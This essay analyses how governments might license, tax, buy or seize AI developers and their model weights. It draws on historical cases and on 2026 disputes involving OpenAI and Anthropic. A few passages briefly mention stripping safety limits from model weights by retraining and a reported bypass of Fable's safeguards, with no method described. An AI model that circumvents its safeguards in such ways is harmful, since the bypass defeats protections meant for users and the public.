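The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal research money. The government keeps a free license for its own purposes and "march-in" rights, which allow the funding agency to make the owner license the invention to someone else. The agency can do this if the owner is not bringing the invention into practical use, if health or safety needs are going unmet, or if an exclusive licensee breaks a promise to manufacture in the United States. Patients' groups have repeatedly asked the government to march in on expensive drugs, and it has refused. The Biden administration drafted guidance that would let agencies consider price, and the Trump administration has not withdrawn it, according to the American Institute of Physics.

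On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard University that his department was starting the march-in process. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* calls this unprecedented. Lutnick also threatened to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had failed to report on time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists two other alleged failures, concerning American manufacturing and practical use. Harvard had until September 5 to list every patent that came from federal grants and prove that it had complied.

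These are legitimate grounds under the Act, but the letter came during a much wider dispute in which the administration had already cut off much of Harvard's research funding. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the law, replied that oversight must be "applied evenly" (IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025)). Officials had left the power unused for 45 years, so a court would have no ordinary practice to compare the decision with, which makes the power easy to turn against a single opponent.

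Some people now want the government to manage the research it funds like a venture investor. Allen (2026) rejects the idea in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*. Either approach would affect frontier AI only marginally, because little of it depends on federal research money.

### Licenses in an emergency

International law allows compulsory licenses within limits. The TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on intellectual property, generally requires a government to seek a voluntary license first, but lets it skip this step in an emergency. In either case, the patent owner must receive adequate payment. WTO members declared in 2001 that each country can decide what grounds justify a compulsory license.

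Brazil used this freedom in 2007 to license efavirenz, an HIV drug, and set Merck's royalty at 1.5 percent. Merck called it an "expropriation of intellectual property." The treaty is stricter about semiconductor technology, which governments may license only for noncommercial public use or to correct anticompetitive behavior. A country therefore could not use an ordinary compulsory license to help its companies copy patented AI chips for sale.

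The European Union adopted its own crisis regulation in December 2025. During a declared cross-border crisis, the European Commission can grant a single compulsory license valid throughout the EU, as a last resort when companies have not reached a voluntary agreement. Previously, each country had to issue its own license, which made it difficult to organize production across several countries.

### What a license of model weights would have to order

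In 2019 Google received a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most leading language models. Competitors have been building transformers for years, but they don't have the weights of Google's Gemini model, which Google keeps secret. If Congress let everyone use the patent, competitors would still lack the weights, because the usual compulsory license only removes the patent holder's legal right to exclude others.

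A compulsory license of weights would have to order the developer to deliver a specified version of the model, along with the software and instructions for running it. The order would also have to settle whether licensees get later versions. This goes well beyond the patent cases, in which the inventor had already voluntarily published a description of the invention. The law can protect trade secrets as property, so the developer would probably demand compensation for a taking.

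The benefits would also differ. American chemists in 1919 had the German descriptions but lacked the skill to use them, and needed years to catch up. A company that received a model's weights could run the model almost at once if it had enough chips. But the company could not learn from the weights how to train a better model, because they do not contain the training data or a record of the methods. It might therefore learn much less from the model than Du Pont did from making dyes.

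Setting the royalty would be difficult. Suppose a model earns its developer $4 billion a year, and competition from licensees would reduce that to $2.5 billion. If the licensees sell $6 billion of services, they would have to pay 25 percent of their sales to cover the developer's $1.5 billion loss. Brazil's 1.5 percent royalty would bring the developer only $90 million. The rate would also have to be set quickly. If that took as long as many of the atomic patent claims did, the model would be obsolete by the time the rate was decided.

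Security matters more for weights than for patents because every licensee would hold a copy that someone could steal. A patent owner can sue a licensee who breaks the terms and stop production, but nobody can recall stolen weights. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others, adding ten licensees to the original owner raises the chance of at least one theft from 2 percent to about 20 percent. The order would therefore have to set security standards, require inspections and probably exclude companies that could not meet the standards.

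The risk of misuse further weakens the case for licensing. A company with a license for indigo could only make dye, but a company with a model's weights can retrain the model to ignore its safety limits, and so can anyone who steals them. The danger is greatest for models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its skill at breaking into software. A license limited to older, less dangerous models would be safer but worth much less to the companies that received it.

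A government could reduce these risks by having the developer or an approved data center run the model for licensees, who could adapt it to their own work without receiving the weights. Licensees would then depend on whoever ran the model, so they would need protection against slow service and unfair prices, much as railroad customers did. For most purposes, this seems a better way to widen access than handing out copies of the weights.

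Even a secure license might help established companies more than new ones. Most of the gains after 1956 came from small and new companies, in markets that Bell did not control. Running a frontier model takes a great many chips, and the companies with the most are large cloud providers, some of which already own part of a leading developer. Without access to computing power on fair terms, a startup with a license could be in the same position as a telephone maker whose products Bell refused to connect.

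Developers also replace their models far more often than chemical companies replaced their dyes. The German patents stayed useful for years after a single seizure, but model weights may be out of date within a year of delivery. A government that wanted lasting access would have to issue a new order for each new model, and developers would soon account for future orders in their investment plans.

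## Government shareholdings, from Anglo-Persian Oil to AI companies

A compulsory license for an AI model covers only one version of it, while a shareholder has a claim on whatever the company builds next. The 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI companies differ in how much the public would own and whether its shares would carry votes. Older government shareholdings show that a government's share of a company's income can differ greatly from its control over the company.

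### The British navy's oil company

William Knox D'Arcy, who had made a fortune in mining, began funding a search for oil in Persia in 1901. When the money ran low, the Burmah Oil Company took over most of the cost. The drillers struck oil in 1908, and Burmah founded the Anglo-Persian Oil Company the next year. By 1914 the company needed more capital, and the British navy, which was switching from coal to oil, needed a reliable supplier.

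That June, Winston Churchill, the navy minister, asked the House of Commons for money to buy control of the company. According to the Press Association's *Persian Oilfields*, he argued that the purchase would secure the navy's oil supply, let the government control the price of its fuel, and stop Shell from taking over the company. The government put in £2 million for ordinary shares, £1,000 for preference shares and £199,000 for debentures, a kind of bond. The Spectator (1914) reported that this brought the company's capital to about £4.8 million and gave the government most of the shares. The money was new investment in the company, so D'Arcy and Burmah did not have to sell anything.

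The government also appointed two directors who could veto any decision. To reassure the other directors, the Treasury wrote that it would use the veto only on general policy, such as foreign and military matters, a sale of the company, new oilfields, or oil sales that might endanger the navy's supply. The other directors could appeal a veto to the Treasury and the navy. The letter was not binding, and the government did not publish it until 1929 (Hansard 1929).

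The government seems never to have used the veto. It published the letter to explain why it would not force the company to cut petrol prices, which it considered in line with world prices anyway. In 1955 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, R. A. Butler, told Parliament that the government did not interfere in commercial management and had no figures on how often it had voted its shares. When Jo Grimond, a Liberal MP, asked why it kept the shares, Butler replied that the company had been "extremely profitable" (Hansard, 1955).

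The British government had invested £4.25 million in cash in Anglo-Persian Oil by 1921, and Hansard (1937) gives its income from the company up to 1937 as almost £16 million. It sold its shares in the company, by then called British Petroleum (BP), in stages between 1977 and 1987. Hansard (1994) lists gross proceeds of £8.3 billion, although inflation accounts for much of the increase over the original investment and part of the holding came from a later purchase.

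By April 1951, the British government had owned most of the company for 37 years, but its shares did not keep it well informed. That month, as Iran was nationalizing the company's oilfields, the Treasury wrote to ask for consultation "in good time" about anything that might affect its position there. The government's stake also made a dispute over oil revenue look like one between two governments, though Britain depended so heavily on Iranian oil that it would probably have intervened anyway.

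When the government sold its last large holding in October 1987, it gave up its special rights at BP's request. By the end of December, Kuwait's state investment office held 18 percent of the company, according to a memo by Moore, a Treasury official. The Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, conceded that the old rights could have stopped an undesirable takeover. The government instead used competition law to make Kuwait cut its stake to 9.9 percent. It could therefore decide who controlled the company without owning shares.

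### Comsat's presidential directors

The US Congress tried almost the opposite arrangement in 1962. The Communications Satellite Act created Comsat, a private company that would run the American part of a worldwide satellite network, and gave the government seats on its board but no shares. Taxpayers had financed the rockets and much of the research, while AT&T had paid for its own experimental satellite, Telstar. Several senators called the bill a giveaway of public technology and filibustered it, until the Senate voted to end a filibuster for the first time since 1927.

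Comsat sold $200 million of stock in 1964, half to communications companies and half to the public. The President named three of its fifteen directors, subject to Senate approval. Three votes were too few to block a decision, and the Act gave these directors no special powers or instructions. The Federal Communications Commission had much more influence because it regulated Comsat's rates, and NASA launched the satellites. Comsat put the first commercial communications satellite into orbit in 1965, but the presidential directors had no obvious part in that. Lockheed Martin finished buying the company in 2000.

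### Intel and the deals around it

The Trump administration acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It converted grants for chip factories into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Intel had expected to receive the $8.9 billion in grants without giving up stock, although the deal freed it from some conditions on earlier grants.

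The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its contract manufacturing business. That right makes selling the business more expensive for the other shareholders, so the government has some influence over an important decision even though its stake is mostly passive.

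Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, which would make the government's stake worth more than $40 billion. Other chip stocks had also risen sharply, so the gain is weak evidence that the government was a useful shareholder.

In June 2025 the administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president veto certain plant closures, a headquarters move and some other decisions. That September U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary threatened to use the veto. The government's stake in Intel, by contrast, provides income but hardly any votes.

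The administration has bought stakes in more than twenty companies, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. In return for export licenses, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, but no shares.

### The Sanders bill, clause by clause

Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in stock. Sanders turned the idea into a Senate bill in June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That reaches well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies the bill would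 affect.

Under the tax, each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The government would pay nothing for the shares, whereas Anglo-Persian received £2.2 million to spend on its business. A company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over 60 percent.

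The government would receive half of every class of stock, presumably including the special Anthropic class that gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes.

The tax is "one-time" only in a limited sense, because a company that later issued shares to investors or employees would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose the government owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price. The company is now worth $110 billion. The government's half is worth $55 billion and the new investors' shares are worth $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. They would lose $5 billion each time the company raised $10 billion, a serious burden in an industry that raises money so often.

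Companies would have 90 days to split their AI business from everything else. Google would have to separate its models and data centers from its advertising business, even though advertising uses AI too. An AI company also could not belong to a company in another line of business, so Amazon and Google would apparently have to give up their Anthropic shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission needed two decades to break up the electricity holding companies, whose power plants were much easier to tell apart than a company's AI and non-AI operations.

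A commission of seven would manage the shares. The President would choose four commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

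**Votes and directors.** The commissioners would vote the public's shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would also put as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allowed. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but these representatives could pursue the commission's goals at the shareholders' expense without being sued.

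**Payouts and sales.** Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less its running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care. None of the money could be used to bail out an AI company. The bill provides that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, but does not otherwise forbid sales. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported, incorrectly, that the fund could not sell its shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect it to sell shares regularly.

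### OpenAI, Trump and Anthropic

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Altman had already raised the idea of a government stake with the administration in early 2025. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, and that other leading developers would be expected to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described the talks as "conceptual" and put the stake's value at more than $40 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time.

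At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The shares would be worth just as much to the public whatever the motives, but these motives are a reason to ask what OpenAI would get in return.

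Trump has been enthusiastic but vague about government stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public." Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as candidates. Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred equity to cash payouts.

The same article described Anthropic as "sitting it out." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. The company has also backed capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Sanders's bill cites an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund as evidence that the industry supports the idea. But a fund can buy its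 shares on the market, so a company can support a fund without supporting a 50 percent tax.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI and the government do not appear to have announced an agreement, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress. Congress has not passed the Sanders bill either. Roll Call judged in June that it was unlikely to become law under Republican control. That control ends in January 2027, but the bill will lapse at the same time and would have to be reintroduced, and Trump could veto it.

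### What each stake would bring

OpenAI's November valuation was $1.25 trillion, and the United States has about 340 million residents. The table applies the Sanders bill's 5 percent payout to both stakes.

| | 5 percent of OpenAI | 50 percent of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| Value per resident | $184 | $1,838 |
| Yearly payout | $3.1 billion | $31.3 billion |
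| Yearly payout per resident | $9 | $92 |

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, promises more than $1,000 a year for everyone. That figure depends on taking half of companies worth a combined $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth only about $1.4 trillion at their November valuations, so most of the money would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other businesses.

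The payouts also need a source of cash, which Sanders expects to be company dividends. OpenAI would have to pay $62.5 billion in dividends a year to supply the fund with $31.3 billion, because the other half would go to its other shareholders. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the government could also borrow against the shares.

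The payments in the table don't depend on whether the shares carry votes. With 5 percent of ordinary voting shares, the government could rarely change the result of a vote. With exactly 50 percent, it could block anything that needed a majority, and it would usually win elections for directors too, since many small shareholders never vote. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could give the government a veto over dangerous releases without providing any income.

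### A regulator that profits

A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it held back one of the company's models. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose $6.25 billion and a 50 percent stake $62.5 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting an industry and judging its safety, although it owned no shares in the private reactors.

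Supporters can reply that the government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so it gains when companies do well. But the tax applies to every company, so officials have little reason to care if customers leave OpenAI for a competitor. They would have a reason if the government owned shares only in OpenAI. Equal stakes in all the developers would remove that reason, but the government would still profit from lax rules for the industry as a whole. The Sanders bill tries to solve this by ordering the commission to put public safety and its other goals ahead of profit where necessary. But Congress would still spend the payouts, and might not welcome a commission that made them smaller.

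### One owner for every competitor

If Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI by cutting its price, an investor who owns half of each company loses overall, because the customer has only moved between them and now pays less. Such an investor would prefer that they compete less. A 2018 study by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent, although other economists dispute the result. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* criticizes the Sanders bill, under which a single commission would vote half the shares of every large AI company.

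The bill would bar the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' behavior. That answers the worry about prices, but it could defeat one of the bill's main purposes, which for Sanders is to let the public slow AI down. If the commission made only OpenAI delay a dangerous model, Anthropic or Google could release a similar one first. If it made all three wait, it would arguably be coordinating competitors. A regulator could impose the same delay on everyone without owning any shares.

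### Favors and pressure

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a mostly libertarian legal blog, asks progressives whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. The commission's safeguards may be weaker than they look, because the leaders of the congressional majority would write all the lists of candidates, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president.

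Bearer-Friend and Polcz think voluntary share deals would be worse than legislation. They describe such deals as companies "bribing Trump to stall regulation," and warn that this administration or the next could undo them without consulting the public. A law would at least apply the same published terms to every company. They are convincing on this point, because a company that needs official approval for its next model will find it hard to refuse a request for shares, and officials who have just accepted those shares will find it hard to withhold approval. This supports legislation over private bargains, but it does not show that the public's share should be 50 percent or carry votes.

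Some ordinary savers would lose from the tax because their pension funds own the affected companies. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per resident, so on paper anyone with less than about $41,000 in these companies would gain more from the fund than they lost on their own shares. Most Americans own much less than that. But share prices would probably fall once directors could put other goals ahead of profit, and the calculation assumes they would not.

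### A tax or a taking

The Volokh Conspiracy post argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it, and that the Constitution therefore requires just compensation. Otherwise the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. The post also rejects Sanders's claim that the public is owed a share because AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective work. It argues that almost every product depends on earlier knowledge, and that giving stock to the government would not compensate the particular writers whose work the companies used.

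Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax does not have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into the Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. The case supports taxes in kind, but Maryland took only a tenth of the shells, and owning them gave it no say in how the oyster packers ran their businesses. Half the voting stock would give the government a large say in how a company is run, which makes the tax look much more like a taking. A lower tax paid in nonvoting shares would be easier to defend.

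Even if the courts accept that the measure is a tax, it faces a second constitutional problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. A state with 3 percent of the country's people would have to supply 3 percent of the revenue, even if it had no AI companies. This rule would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few states. Sanders's bill tries to avoid it by calling its tax an excise on AI activity, which only has to be uniform across the country. The courts would have to decide whether the tax really is an excise. Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, see real uncertainty about how the Supreme Court would treat a tax on wealth.

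The label has some precedent. During and after the First World War, Congress charged companies an excise on doing business, based on the value of their capital stock, and the Supreme Court upheld it. But the rate was about $1 for every $1,000 of stock, while Sanders would take $500. Congress could avoid both constitutional questions by paying for the shares, as Britain did in 1914, but half of OpenAI would cost about $625 billion.

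## The steel seizure of 1952 and the legal limits on taking over an AI developer

On April 8, 1952, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized this, and the Supreme Court gave the mills back to their owners less than eight weeks later. Its ruling is the main legal obstacle to a president who wants to take over an AI developer without asking Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover if it paid for the company. In 2026, the executive branch has gained considerable influence over AI developers without owning any of them.

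### Truman's order

The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a strike for April 9. A federal board had recommended a wage increase, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government, which controlled prices, let them charge much more for steel. Truman feared that a long strike would leave the troops short of weapons, so he told Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and run them. Sawyer kept the companies' presidents on as managers for the government, and daily work hardly changed.

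Truman could have tried to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Congress had passed this law over his veto and that people saw it as hostile to labor. The union had already postponed the strike for 99 days. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the government's lawyer claimed in court that the President had inherent power to act in an emergency and that judges could not control that power, but the trial judge disagreed.

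The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's authority had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice William O. Douglas added that a seizure obliges the government to pay the owners, and that only Congress can authorize one because only Congress can raise the funds.

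After the ruling, the workers went on strike for 53 days. The settlement raised their wages, and the government let the price of steel go up.

### Jackson's three levels

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* has had more influence than Black's. It ranks a president's power by what Congress has done.

| Level | What Congress has done | The President's power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
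| First | Authorized the action | Strongest | Wilson's takeover of the railroads in 1917 |
| Second | Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, and dependent on events | Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus |
| Third | Shown that it opposes the action | Weakest | Truman's seizure of the steel mills |

Jackson put the steel seizure at the third level because Congress had passed several laws on seizing property, and Truman had followed none of them. He also rejected the idea that a war makes the President "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants."

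A statute helps the government only if it covers the business the government wants to seize. In 1943 Congress let the President take over plants where labor disputes threatened war production. Roosevelt used this law against Montgomery Ward, a retailer and mail-order company, and in 1944 soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. One court ruled that the law did not cover a retailer, but a higher court reversed that ruling. The government returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

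### Laws a president could use against an AI developer

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the President requisition property for national defense, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A court could take the lapse as a sign that Congress does not want presidents to seize companies, which would put the takeover of an AI developer at Jackson's third level. The government could reply that the takeover belongs at the second level because Congress has never addressed the question for AI. Either way, the President would lack the clear permission that Wilson had.

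Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the President place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for military or atomic use. If an owner refuses to fill an order, the President can take over the plant, with fair compensation. A special model for the armed forces might qualify, but Claude or ChatGPT would fit poorly because anyone can buy them.

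The rest of the Defense Production Act is more useful to a president, though most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Its main power lets the government require a company to fill defense orders before other orders. The government could use it to make a cloud company give a military project first claim on its chips.

The Act gives the government less clear authority to make a developer drop its safety rules. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its ban on mass surveillance is a regular term, and that a model retrained without the ban is a product it does not supply. The government could answer that a restriction on how the military uses a product is not an ordinary term of sale.

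The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Congress could go much further than any of these laws. It could buy a developer, condemn it, or let the President run it during a defined emergency. It could also pass a narrower law that only lets the government block dangerous models. Under the Senate draft that Stan described in September, a company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court.

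### Are model weights property?

A government might want a copy of a model's weights instead of the whole company. Developers keep their weights secret, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets.

Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on safety data for its pesticides and had given the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get the products approved. The agency wanted to use the data to judge competitors' products and to publish some of it. The Court held that these uses could be a taking for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the law had promised to protect trade secrets. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, because it knew by then that Congress had changed the law to allow these uses.

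Congress could apply the same reasoning to AI by requiring developers to hand over their weights before releasing a model. A developer that then released one would have accepted the terms. But in the 2015 raisin reserve case, the Court refused to extend the argument to farmers. The government had claimed that growers gave up part of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand something in return, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides.

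A frontier model that can help people break into computers probably resembles a pesticide more than a raisin. The case for giving the government a copy without payment would be weaker if the model were harmless, or if the government wanted the weights for its own use rather than to check the model's safety.

### When a restriction becomes a taking

Most rules that cost a company money are not takings. In 1978 the Supreme Court let New York City stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. Courts still use the test from that case, which considers how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A delay is usually not enough to count as a taking. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically one.

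Developers would therefore have a weak claim if a regulator held back a model for a few months. They might not get much compensation even for a permanent ban. The Court has said that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new rules could make their property worthless. Investors in frontier AI would also struggle to argue that regulation surprised them, since developers have warned for years that their products could be dangerous.

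Placing government evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would probably not be a taking either. In 2021 the Court ruled against a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms, but it made an exception for reasonable safety inspections.

When the government takes over a company's management, it may have to compensate the owner even if little changes in how the company runs. In 1943 the government nominally controlled a coal mine for under six months while the owner's managers kept running it. In 1951 the Supreme Court found that this was a taking and awarded the owner $2,241.46 for the loss caused by a wage increase that the government had ordered.

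### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic is a better example than OpenAI because it has a market price. The choice of method changes the cost by more than a trillion dollars.

| Basis for the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value around December 1, at $110 a share | About $2 trillion |
| Market value at the November offering price | $1.5 trillion |
| Money the company raised in May and November 2026 | About $182 billion |

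Nearly all the difference between the first and third rows comes from profits that investors expect. Suppose they want a return of 10 percent a year, and expect Anthropic to earn nothing for five years and then $322 billion a year indefinitely. Those profits are worth about $2 trillion today, but only about $760 billion of that comes from the first ten years. A court that refused to count profits after the tenth year, on the ground that nobody can predict AI that far ahead, would cut the price by more than 60 percent.

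American courts normally award market value, which includes whatever a buyer would pay for future profits. But this covers only the property the government takes, which may not be the whole business. In 1925 the Supreme Court denied a family compensation for its corn-canning business after the government took the farmland it depended on. In 1949 the Court required the government to compensate a laundry's owner for lost customers as well as for the property, because the Army had taken over the business and operated it during the war.

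These cases give a government a reason to take as little as possible. If it condemned only Anthropic's weights, it could argue that they will soon be obsolete and are worth far less than $2 trillion. Anthropic would reply that it has little left to sell once somebody else can use its best model. If the government also took over the staff, customers and contracts, it would struggle to avoid paying the full price.

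Congress could not set a low price by law. It tried in 1888, when it authorized the purchase of a private lock and dam in Pennsylvania but excluded the value of the owner's right to collect tolls from the compensation. The Supreme Court ruled that courts decide what compensation is just, and that it had to include the value of that right.

Congress could lower the price by regulating first. If a licensing law reduced Anthropic's market value to $1.2 trillion, a later purchase would cost that much. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned purchase, so the owners would try to show that the licensing law was only a first step toward the purchase.

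### Free speech

Developers could also argue that controlling a model means controlling speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for model weights, since people cannot read them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

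Claims about the government's motives have a better chance. ABC won its order against the FCC by showing that officials were probably punishing it for what it had broadcast, and an AI company that had criticized the president could make the same argument. Compensation would not settle such a claim, because a government that bought a newspaper at full price to silence it would still violate the First Amendment.

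### How far the executive went in 2026

The Trump administration took six main steps toward controlling AI developers in 2026, none of which transferred ownership.

| Date | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Two procurement statutes |
| June 2 | Trump asks developers to submit models for review before release | An executive order that puts no duty on companies |
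| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | Export control law, though its application is disputed |
| Late June | OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None named |
| September | Six companies sign a safety accord | None, because it is voluntary |
| December | The same companies accept deadlines, including one for hiring auditors | None, because it is voluntary |

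**The Pentagon's label.** Anthropic sold Claude to the military, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses," and it refused. In March he formally declared it a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. Military contractors could no longer use Claude for defense work.

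Hegseth made two designations under separate statutes, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one unlawful, saying that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

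The government can usually refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. It is less clear whether Congress meant the 2018 law behind the second designation to cover a supplier that is open about its limits, or only one that might secretly sabotage its products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

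**The export ban.** On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about the danger. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

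The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose a license requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the Act covers this case. A user gets answers without receiving the weights or the code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department also cited a rule on military intelligence in a few named countries, although its letter covered foreigners from every country. The government could argue that competitors can extract some of the technology by training their own models on a model's answers.

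Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for the weights but much less clear for remote use. He notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests many members thought the law did not already cover remote access, although it is weaker evidence than Congress's decision in 1947 not to allow seizures.

The government relented before any court decided the question. It first let Anthropic supply selected partners, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported, and full access returned around the start of July. By then Anthropic had lost almost three weeks of sales of its best models, probably without any right to compensation.

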